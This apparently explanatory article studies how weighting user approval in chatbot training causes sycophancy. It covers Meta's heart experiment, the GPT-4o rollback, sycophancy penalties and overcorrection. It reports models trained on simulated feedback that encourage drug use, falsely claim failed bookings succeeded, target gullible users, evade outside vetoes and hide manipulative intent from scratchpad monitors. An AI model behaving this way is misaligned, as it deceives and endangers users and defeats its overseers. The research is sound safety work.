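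This habit came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the heart model learned to treat the goodbye as one reason for the heart. But goodbyes can explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If the extra 2.1% of messages with a "bye" each earned hearts at twice the average rate, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from tone, which is harder to recognise as an exploit because some users may prefer it.

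The heart model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, although users did leave hearts on factual answers they thought were correct. It penalised justified refusals too. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely reduced that bias, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to contain it. For future versions, they suggest counting hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, which is a form of gate.

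The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the experiment shows that adding approval to the training reward changes how a model treats real people. It provides no direct evidence about sycophancy, because the published measures don't include agreement with false claims, factual accuracy or later use of the chatbot. The heart-trained versions may have been just more cheerful, or they may also have been less willing to correct people.

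### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

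OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI, together they weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have played a part. It published no weights and no experiment that removed one change at a time.

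The explanation is plausible, since adding a signal reduces the influence of the others even if their weights stay the same. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and initially has all the influence. If the developer adds an uncorrelated signal with the same spread and a weight of 0.5, the primary signal's influence falls to 80%. Changes that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. In the café example, the correct answer A leads the agreeable answer B by 0.16 under the grounding-heavy weights. Two changes that each favoured B by 0.06 would leave A ahead, but a third would put B ahead, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

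Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which information remembered about a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This fits the experiments in which a short profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement without further training.

Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed datasets, had expert staff try it, ran safety checks and conducted a small A/B test, in which some users received the new model and others the old one. The dataset results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model trained partly on thumbs ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The test could confirm that training had made the model more popular, but it was poorly suited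 to detecting whether flattery was the reason.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Despite these impressions, OpenAI released the update because the figures were favourable and users had liked it. It later said that this was the wrong decision.

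The testers' doubts should have prompted a specific test. A few dozen prompts in which users held false beliefs or described reckless plans might have shown the problem before launch. The doubts alone were weaker grounds for cancelling the release than they seem in hindsight. A company that cancelled every release over a vague impression would release very little, and testers may feel uneasy about many models that turn out to be fine. OpenAI gives no record of how often such doubts prove correct.

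OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and publish each update's known limitations. It had not expected this update to be noticeable and had not announced it in advance. The company acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

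In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help when people regret following bad advice, because their regret could count against the answer, but it would help less with the café owner who takes answer A's advice and never sees the losses it prevented.

The incident is the clearest case of sycophancy in a widely used product after its developer increased the role of user feedback. It is weaker evidence that the feedback caused the sycophancy, because everything public about the training comes from the company, several changes happened at once, and the company published no measurement of how sycophantic the model was before and after them.

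### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more extreme case, in which a model was trained almost entirely on approval. Language models played the users and rated the responses, because using real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The team collected conversations, trained the model with the highest-rated ones as good examples and the lowest-rated ones as bad examples, and repeated the process with the new model.

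The experiments used four settings in which the researchers expected problems. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed and users could not see the error. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something risky. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

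The model was Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained for safety. At first it behaved well in nearly all cases, but within a few rounds of training it learned to do harm in every setting. It told a chef with a history of overdose to take a small amount of heroin before a critic's visit. It reported that failed bookings had succeeded. It reassured a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug would probably make little difference, and it praised Stalin's methods to a user who asked about political violence.

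The simulated users in these runs all rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues therefore trained other models with mostly sensible users. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might supply. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

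In one comparison, two users had the same name and sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model advised the independent user to explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible user that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

Such a small minority is enough because the formula for the ideal policy reweights the answers to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the notes about the user. The 98% of users who reward good advice therefore influence only the answers they get themselves, provided the model can tell the two groups apart and trains on enough examples of each. In further tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model could also learn the difference from arbitrary traits, small differences in the first message, or the user's next reply, though in some cases it distinguished the groups a little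 less well.

A café chatbot could do the same on a smaller scale. It might give answer A to owners whose saved notes suggest they welcome criticism, and answer B to owners who seem easily discouraged. Average approval would be high, and testers who used prompts without such notes would find nothing wrong.

### Vetoes that help and vetoes that backfire

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of training on approval by having an outside rater, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tested four versions of the veto. One used a general instruction to identify harm, and another used a written set of principles. The third rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed any conversation above 2. The fourth kept the vetoed conversations as bad examples.

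The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none solved the problem or was clearly the best, and combining the five-point scale with bad examples did not give the sum of their benefits. They failed for two different reasons.

In the therapy and political settings, the outside rater recognised most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them. It trained only on conversations that passed the rater's veto, but approval still ranked these, so the model could learn from the borderline ones which kinds of replies earned more approval. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently receive higher ratings, the model can become more indulgent than anything in its training data.

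In the booking and risky-advice settings, the rater missed much of the harm. The veto stopped the booking model from claiming success after an error, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, so that the failure would not matter. One user who wanted a pass for an international film festival wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The model agreed they could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. This advice sounds reasonable, and a user would be much less likely to discover the deception than if a promised ticket never arrived.

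Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's results on standard tests. On one sycophancy benchmark, where higher scores are worse, the original model scored 0.14, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored 0.13, and a therapy model trained with added safety data scored 0.06. A developer who relied on this benchmark would have concluded that the model trained with vulnerable users was unchanged and the therapy model was much improved.

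When the models were asked to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, their reasoning gave only limited warning of harmful advice. They sometimes planned to manipulate the user, but more often they argued that the advice was in the user's interest. A monitor that looked for stated bad intentions would miss most such cases.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided what their simulated users would reward. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but provides little evidence about how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority would be enough, which their 2% result supports if the chatbot has similarly clear information about its users. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback.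 This is suggestive, but a handful of cases on companion apps can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the kind of user those apps attract.

### What the four kinds of evidence can show

The studies have different strengths. The table's second column shows whether each study could separate the effect of approval from other changes in training, and the third shows whether it measured agreement with false or harmful ideas.

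| | Real users | Isolated the effect of approval | Measured harmful agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | No, but reward models trained on human preferences | In theory and when selecting answers | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No published figures |
| Williams and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

No row has a yes in every column. A study that did would resemble Meta's experiment, with real users and several weights on approval, but would also test each version on questions where the user is wrong. Companies that already run A/B tests could do this with fairly little extra work, because they could measure offline how often each version agrees with mistaken users, without exposing more users to a bad model.

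Until someone publishes such a study, the causal claim has to rest on several results combined. Meta's experiment is strong evidence that a modest weight on approval changes a deployed model's behaviour, and the preference data gives reason to expect that the model will also agree with users more. The GPT-4o update is consistent with this. But Meta's versions became cheerful and eager to say goodbye, which nobody would have predicted from studies of sycophancy alone. The effect of approval depends on which reactions the developer collects and when users give them. Training on hearts rewards warm endings, while training on thumbs-downs may penalise unwelcome corrections more directly.

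The size of the effect is even less certain. Open models trained on annotators' preferences showed only small and inconsistent increases in sycophancy, and the severe failures in the simulations occurred with simulated users designed to reward them. Neither result is a good estimate of the effect in a commercial chatbot whose training gives approval a small weight among several other signals.

The models are also fairly old. More capable ones should get more facts right, so training would have less false agreement to amplify on questions with clear answers. They are probably also better at predicting what a particular user wants to hear, which could matter more on questions of judgement, such as whether to open a second café.

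## Adding a penalty for sycophancy

A designer who suspects that a reward favours agreement can score each answer for sycophancy and subtract that score. The grounding score already penalises some sycophancy. The agreeable café answer B loses marks for grounding because it confirms a one-year payback that the owner's figures contradict. But if the owner asks about a name for the new shop and the model calls it brilliant, a grounding scorer has no document to check that against. The same problem arises when someone describes a quarrel with a business partner and the model says they did nothing wrong. User ratings won't correct excessive praise or moral validation either, because users like both.

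Teaching a model to reject false claims may not make it praise users less. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) disabled a tiny set of weights that two open models relied on when agreeing with false claims. They found no consistent evidence that the same weights also cause excessive praise or moral validation.

When a fault lowers the grounding score and raises the sycophancy score, the reward counts it twice. With the grounding-heavy weights, B loses 0.21 relative to the correct answer A for poor grounding. A sycophancy penalty with a weight of 0.2 takes off another 0.18, which nearly doubles the loss for what is largely one fault. A designer might want a penalty that large for false agreement, but the grounding weight alone no longer shows its size. To avoid the overlap, the designer can lower the grounding weight or have the sycophancy scorer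 judge only praise and validation.

### The smallest penalty that stops agreement rising

Shapira and colleagues, whose formula describes how training amplifies agreement, also derive a penalty to prevent it. On prompts where the user's belief is false, they replace the reward r with

r − λA

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. On all other prompts, the reward stays as it was, so agreeing with a user who is right costs nothing.

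In the formula for the ideal policy, subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies its factor e^(βr) by e^(−βλ). The average factor for agreeing answers therefore falls from m₁ to e^(−βλ)·m₁, while the average for corrections stays at m₀. If a share p of answers agreed before training, the share afterwards is

p·e^(−βλ)·m₁ / (p·e^(−βλ)·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

This equals p when e^(−βλ)·m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising:

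λ* = max{ 0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀) }

The maximum sets the penalty to zero on prompts where corrections already have the larger factor, because training makes agreement rarer on those prompts even without a penalty.

In the earlier example, with β = 1, m₁ = 3 and m₀ = 2, training raised agreement from 40% to 50%. The formula gives λ* = log 1.5, or about 0.405. The penalty multiplies m₁ by two-thirds, which makes it equal to m₀, and agreement returns to 40%.

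Many policies would keep agreement at 40%, including one that ignored the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of these, theirs is the closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the policy that training would produce without the penalty. The penalty therefore changes only the split between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. If training makes one correction three times as likely as another because it is clearer, the penalty leaves that ratio unchanged.

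The guarantee is modest, because a model that endorsed 40% of false beliefs before training still endorses 40% of them afterward. Reducing agreement to 20% in the same example would take a λ of about 1.39. The formula can't be used to decide whether that reduction is worthwhile, since it is designed only to keep training from increasing agreement with false beliefs.

The right λ also depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. In the earlier case, where nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and the tenth is absurd, very light training makes agreement rarer, so no penalty is needed. λ* is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5. A team that loosens its penalty for drift should therefore recalculate λ.

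Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, and the values might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on individual prompts. Suppose a model agrees 40% of the time on each of two prompts, and m₁/m₀ is 1.5 on one and 0.8 on the other. A λ of 0.10 holds the average at 40%, but agreement rises to 47.5% on the first prompt and falls to 32.5% on the second. This is a bad trade if the first prompt is about medicine and the second about football, but the average doesn't show it.

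Shapira and colleagues describe this part of their work as theoretical and did not train a model with the penalty. Their proof assumes that training reaches its optimum and that someone can tell which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. The need to identify false beliefs limits where the penalty helps, because a good grounding score can often catch those cases without it. For questions about a shop's name or a quarrel, the designer must first decide what counts as a mistaken view, which the formula does not define.

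### What the penalty does to the café answers

With an approval weight of μ and a penalty of λ times each answer's sycophancy score, the café answers' rewards under the grounding-heavy weights become

A: 0.80 + 0.35μ
B: 0.64 + 0.85μ − 0.9λ
C: 0.635 + 0.50μ − 0.2λ

B now overtakes A only when

μ > (0.16 + 0.9λ) / 0.50 = 0.32 + 1.8λ

With λ = 0.2, B ranks first only when the weight on approval is above 0.68, more than twice the 0.32 required without the penalty. Training starts to make B more likely at a lower weight, about 0.56, where B's reward passes the group's average.

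This protection depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector gives B 0.45 instead of 0.9, perhaps because B's praise is subtle, the threshold at λ = 0.2 falls from 0.68 to 0.50. The calculation also assumes that training adds the scores before normalising them. If training normalises each score separately, a rare penalty becomes strong whatever its original size.

Raising λ further causes a problem even when the detector is perfect. With no approval score and λ above 0.34, the penalty on B lowers the group's average so much that the evasive answer C scores above it, as it did under the hard gate.

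### Ways to detect sycophancy

One way to test for sycophancy without an answer key is to ask the same question several times, changing only the view the user expresses, and compare the answers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used this method, which they took from Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They asked the model Starling-LM for feedback on 200 poems, first with no opinion attached, then with the user saying they liked the poem, and then with the user saying they disliked it. The feedback was more positive than the feedback given with no opinion for 70% of poems when the user liked them, but for only 7% when the user disliked them. If the user's opinion had no effect, the two figures would be about equal.

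A café designer could ask about the second shop once as a hopeful owner and once as a sceptical business partner. The payback time should be thirty months in both answers. However, a model that praises every poem lavishly would pass this test, because its praise doesn't depend on the user. The test also measures a model's behaviour across several prompts, whereas a reward needs a score for each answer. Each answer can be scored during training by comparing it with the model's answer to the same prompt without the user's opinion, but this requires generating extra answers.

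A model judge can score single answers directly. The judge that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used for inappropriate agreement usually matched their own verdicts, so this can work well. But judges can be erratic on finer comparisons. When Papadatos and Freedman asked GPT-4 which of two comments on a poem was more positive, swapping the order of the comments changed its choice in 17.5% of cases, and in 27.5% when they asked it to reason step by step first. They tested only 20 poems, and newer judges may be steadier, but their remedy of judging each pair in both orders and averaging is still sensible. They also tried a small model trained to recognise positive language, but it rated "It's good, however it has flaws" as very slightly more positive than "It's good".

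Papadatos and Freedman's main detector was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. They trained it on about 400 examples to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's activity as it processed an answer. They started with opinion questions and labelled every agreement as sycophantic. A probe trained on these questions alone penalised any agreement, which would include agreeing that the Earth is round. They therefore added questions with known answers, for which they labelled agreement as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. The final probe classified 94% of held-back examples correctly.

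They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, much as in the formula above, and chose λ so that the penalty's standard deviation was three-quarters of the reward's. If the two are uncorrelated, this gives the penalty an effective influence of 36%. A language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the software kept the comment with the highest reward for each poem. With the original reward, choosing from more comments made the selected feedback depend more on the user's opinion, but with the penalty it depended less. A second reward model reduced sycophancy without a penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

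This was early evidence that a penalty of this form can work, but it was an easy test of the detector. The probe's training data included comments on other poems that users said they liked or disliked. More importantly, the language model never trained on the penalised reward, so it had no chance to learn what the probe misses. Shapira and colleagues expect that a model trained against any practical detector would find such errors. They point out that users often imply their views instead of stating them, and that a neutral answer can be hard to tell from mild endorsement.

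### A reward with five terms

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models on a reward designed specifically to reduce sycophancy. They distinguish between changing an answer because someone important disagrees and ignoring the evidence provided. Penalizing only changed answers could make a model stubborn, so they reward it for both resisting pressure and following evidence.

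The researchers wrote 800 groups of prompts about mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each group has one question and two short passages of evidence that support opposite answers. One group asks whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One passage reports that recipients in a Finnish trial kept working and felt better, and the other reports that such schemes reduce the labour supply and would cost trillions. The model first answers from each passage without pressure, which gives two baseline answers. Then a user presented as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate asserts the same opinion in favour of a basic income. With two passages and three users, each group has six pressured prompts. The hardest are those where the laureate's opinion contradicts the evidence.

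A small language model compares texts and estimates the probability that one implies or contradicts another. The reward combines five terms based mainly on these probabilities.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | One minus the probability that the answer contradicts the baseline answer for the same evidence |
| Context fidelity | The probability that the baseline answer implies the new one |
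| Position consistency | When the evidence opposes the user, the probability that the baseline implies the answer minus the probability that it contradicts it |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | One point for hedging, plus the probability that the user's opinion implies the answer |
| Factual correctness | The same formula as context fidelity, used only for mathematics and physics |

The total reward is a weighted sum, with weights that Mohsin and colleagues chose by experiment but do not report. On mathematics and physics questions, context fidelity and factual correctness are the same number, so the reward counts that number twice, once with each weight. Mohsin and colleagues argue that the terms play different roles because removing each one has different effects. But one would expect different effects even from a duplicate, since removing context fidelity changes the reward on all questions,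 while removing factual correctness mainly affects the factual ones.

Training had two phases. The model first learned to imitate the baseline answers, then trained with GRPO on the reward, sampling four answers to each prompt. In an early version, answers had shrunk to fewer than 60 tokens on average by step 400, and the model had drifted far from its starting point. Mohsin and colleagues explain that short, hedged answers all earn similar rewards, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. This explains why training got stuck, but not why the answers became short in the first place. A likely reason is that the pressure-resistance term gives full marks to any answer that contradicts nothing, including one that says almost nothing. The researchers solved the problem with the imitation phase, a stronger penalty for drift and a rule that answers under 60 words earn no reward.

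To find out what each part contributed, they trained Llama 3.1 8B again with one part missing each time.

| Version | Drift under pressure (lower is better) | Faithfulness to evidence | Difference between answers to opposite evidence | Hedging and agreement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| No pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
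| No context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| No position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| No agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| No factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |
| No imitation phase | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.201 | 0.093 |

Removing a term from the reward mostly worsens the measure that resembles it, so the terms do affect different things. But the measures use the same text-comparing model as the reward, and some are hard to interpret. To check them, Mohsin and colleagues scored invented sets of answers. Answers that always gave in to the user scored about 0.75 and 0.77 on the two evidence measures, and answers that never gave in scored almost zero, even though the main results treat higher scores as better. The answers that always gave in scored only 0.008 on the measure of hedging and agreement, so the rise in that measure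 to 0.287 without the agreement penalty probably reflects hedging more than agreement.

Stance consistency is the share of answers given under pressure that don't clearly contradict the baseline answer. Across seven models, it rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on questions of opinion. These gains are small because the models rarely gave in to begin with. Under the Nobel laureate's pressure, Llama 3.1's consistency on opinions fell from 88.7% to 74.1% after the imitation phase, then rose to 95.2% after training with the reward, so the overall gain came from the reward.

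The best evidence comes from SycophancyEval, a public benchmark with kinds of pressure that weren't in the training. In one of its tests, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Training substantially reduced the rate at which models accepted it, by 16 to 17 points in all five models tested. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so the model still accepted the wrong answer more than half the time.

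The reward helped less with the kinds of sycophancy that grounding can't detect. Mohsin and colleagues report improvements of 11 to 18 points in emotional validation and indirectness on another benchmark, ELEPHANT, though they give no detailed table. Moral sycophancy and the tendency to accept a user's framing of a problem did not improve. In a further test, users mentioned the effort they had put into a position, such as three years of arguing for it. Llama 3.1 became no better at resisting this pressure on questions of opinion.

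### Models that stop accepting corrections

A model that ignores whatever users say could do well on all of these tests, because in each one the user's suggestion is wrong. To detect this, researchers also have to include tests in which the user is right.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), whose method is called SMART, includes such a test.

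The SMART paper tests models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the correct answer. Models that had learned from examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The three models trained with SMART, which teaches models to reason according to how uncertain they are, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. One of the three accepted 75.2% when it was simply asked to reason step by step, but it also accepted false suggestions too readily.

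Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both sides of the trade-off. After a model answered a question, a user either insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason or supplied a reference note supporting the right one. The researchers then trained four small open models to resist the unsupported pressure, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

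On a fact-checking dataset, this training made Llama 3.1 give in to pressure 32.9 points less often. But it also corrected its own mistakes 53.7 points less often when it received a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same note as their own view. On a dataset of questions about obscure people and works, the same training made it give in 41.9 points less often and make justified corrections about ten points more often. So overcorrection is avoidable, but it is common. In the three models that learned to resist pressure, at least one measure of justified correction fell in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes by only a point or two. The fourth model, Qwen3, gave in more often after the training.

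Adding examples in which the model should change its mind helped. On the fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 then gave in 26.4 points less often and lost none of its ability to accept evidence. Across all four models, seven of sixteen combinations still failed to improve on both counts. Ma and colleagues found that the internal components behind the two behaviours overlap considerably, which may explain why they are hard to separate through training.

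Newer and larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested four of them on multiple-choice questions in which either the user or a source described as reliable suggested an answer. Half the suggestions were wrong and contradicted a correct answer, and half were right and contradicted a wrong one. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But neither model was good at telling the reliable source's right suggestions from its wrong ones. Opus 5 adopted only 27% of that source's suggestions, and since half of them were right, it can have accepted at most 54% of the right ones. Sonnet 5 adopted 98%, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

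Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered both rates. So did disabling the weights behind false agreement in the two open models, even though these were only 1,000 weights out of billions. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they adopted a user's false belief. This suggests that much factual agreement comes from treating the user's claim as stronger evidence than it is, and less from trying to please the user. If so, a penalty on agreement would teach a model to discount what it reads, unless training also rewards it for accepting well-supported claims.

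None of these studies used the penalty r − λA, which applies only when the user is wrong and so should not discourage justified agreement. A real detector will make mistakes, though, and they matter more when users are usually right. Suppose a model agrees with 100 users, 80 of whom are right. If the detector flags 90% of the unjustified agreement and 10% of the justified agreement, it penalises 18 answers correctly and 8 wrongly, so nearly a third of the penalties train the model to contradict users who are right.

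*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the trade-off between keeping correct answers and fixing wrong ones also changes with the length of reply a model is allowed. Given room to reason, a model can use even a bare "are you sure?" as a prompt to check its work. A developer who measures overcorrection on one-word answers may therefore misjudge a chatbot that writes several paragraphs.

### Cold and evasive answers

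If the café owner's figures had supported the plan, the best answer would have confirmed it. Suppose such an answer scores 0.9 for grounding and matches B on everything else, so its reward before the penalty is 0.85. A detector that treats all agreement as sycophantic would give it a sycophancy score of 0.9. Once λ exceeds about 0.31, the evasive answer C gets a higher reward, so training would favor giving the owner vague warnings about a sound plan.

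A penalty can also make a model cold. Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe partly on examples that paired positive and neutral feedback on a poem the user liked, and labelled the positive feedback sycophantic regardless of whether the poem was good. A model trained against such a detector could learn to withhold deserved praise. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that developers should reduce unwarranted agreement without removing supportive behaviour, which is easier if the detector separates the two. It could judge whether the verdict on the plan is justified and ignore any acknowledgement of the owner's hard work.

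Mohsin and colleagues' training did not seem to make Llama 3.1 contradict users needlessly. When the evidence supported the user's opinion, the trained model kept to its baseline answer 98.4% of the time on factual questions and 97.3% on opinions, slightly more often than before training. The training may have overcorrected the model's feedback on users' work, which went from very slightly more positive when users said the work was their own to slightly less positive. The change is only 2.3 percentage points on 200 prompts, so it may be due to chance.

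Models can also learn to satisfy the detector while leaving the user just as misled. An answer to the café owner might say, "I have to disagree with you about the opening date, which is too ambitious," and then confirm that the shop will pay for itself within a year. A detector that looks for disagreement would find it, even though the answer confirms the expensive mistake. An answer could also mention only the favourable figures and never state a verdict. To detect these answers, a scorer has to identify which of the user's beliefs matters most and check how the answer addresses it, which for the café means calculating how long the shop would take to pay for itself.

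## Limited uses of user feedback

Users know things that hired raters don't. The café owner, for example, knows whether the landlord would lower the rent and how much of the arithmetic needs explaining. Han and colleagues give this as their main reason for training on heart reactions at Meta. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote in advance, so their judgements may not match what everyday users want. An annotator told to favour thorough answers might choose a three-page explanation of payback periods when the owner wouldn't read that much.

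People also differ in the style of help they like, and a preference for short or cheerful answers isn't an error for an expert to correct. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said a single default could not suit everyone and that it would let users choose among several personalities.

Complaints often point to real faults, too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without a user complaint. They damaged good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code, maths and logic, in four ways. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The stronger of two models repaired 86.3% of the damaged answers unaided and 95.6% when the complaint explained the fix. The weaker model went from 42.7%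 to 77.9%. In a smaller test, complaints that said only that something was wrong added 3 percentage points for the stronger model and 10 for the weaker. A developer gets similar information from a thumbs-down, except that these complaints were always justified.

With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the rate of successful revisions rose from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker one. These figures are less reliable because a language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its verdicts also measured compliance more than truth, so a revision could count as a success if the owner insisted that the second shop would pay for itself in a year and the model changed its answer to agree.

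### Complaints as a prompt for expert review

A developer can use complaints to choose which answers an expert reads, and then train only on the expert's verdict. The expert checks each answer against the evidence and records whether it is wrong, badly worded or merely unwelcome. For the correct café answer A, the expert would redo the division and get thirty months, so the owner's thumbs-down would not count against the answer.

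Suppose 1,000 users each rate an answer. Users welcome the truth in 80% of cases, the model is right 90% of the time, and the approval score for each of the four café cases is the chance of a thumbs-up in that case.

| | Answers | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and welcome | 720 | 72 |
| Correct but unwelcome | 180 | 117 |
| Wrong and unwelcome | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong but welcome | 20 | 3 |

Users gave 256 answers a thumbs-down, and 67 of those (26%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. Reviewing answers with a thumbs-down is therefore an efficient way to find errors, but training directly on this feedback would penalise 189 correct answers.

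But complaints reveal only 3 of the 20 sycophantic errors, the ones that users welcomed. Reading 256 randomly chosen answers would reveal about five of the 20. The experts therefore also need a random sample that includes answers with a thumbs-up, and they will judge more independently if they can't see the ratings.

Software can discard some reactions before an expert sees them. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first uses a model to check whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and sets aside thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence. This removes noise but keeps clear verdicts that are mistaken, such as an owner's "No, you're wrong" in reply to a correct answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge whether a complaint would apply to everyone with the same question. Someone who requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has revealed a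 personal need, which is useful in later conversations with that person but not for training the model in general. The filter kept 47.9% of complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the 165 decisions checked.

The expert's own job is harder to automate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took damaged answers that the stronger model had repaired only with the help of a complaint, and had a newer, more capable model compare the repaired answer with the unrepaired one. This judge preferred the repaired answer in only 54.6% of cases. It almost always preferred an undamaged original to its damaged copy, so it could detect the fault when nothing else had changed. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes of style, which seem to have skewed its choices. A model that reviews complaints may therefore miss faults that other models can't find without users.

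### Style from users, facts from elsewhere

Developers could also let users judge how an answer is worded while other scorers judge whether it is correct. One way is to write several versions of an answer with the same verdict and figures, and train on users' choices among them. The equivalent in a composite reward is to subtract from each answer's approval the average approval of all answers with the same verdict. Suppose a kinder version of answer A opens with what is promising about the plan and earns an approval of 0.45 instead of 0.35. The average of the two is 0.40, so the kinder version scores +0.05 and the original −0.05. The agreeable answer B is compared only with other answers that confirm the plan, so its approval of 0.85 gives it no advantage over A.

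However, tone and content are not fully separable. "The shop may take a little longer than you hoped" is gentler than "thirty months" but less precise, and users might prefer it because it is gentler. Similarly, in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, approval still ranked the answers that passed the outside vetoes. A developer can test whether a version is too vague by asking readers how long the shop would take to pay for itself, and drop any version that leaves them unsure.

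Ratings also reflect qualities other than tone and accuracy, such as a reply's speed and length. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), replies that arrived within ten seconds averaged 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for those that took over thirty. Highly rated messages averaged 2,123 characters and poorly rated ones 1,275. Both correlations were weak, but training can amplify weak preferences. The study also measured users' satisfaction separately from an objective score. For two of four user groups, it estimated that always using the coach's software tools, rather than never using them, would raise the objective score but lower satisfaction. Adding the two scores together would have hidden this conflict.

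### A ceiling on approval

With an ordinary weight, every increase in approval raises the reward. A cap stops this at a chosen level c:

R = Q + μ · min(a, c)

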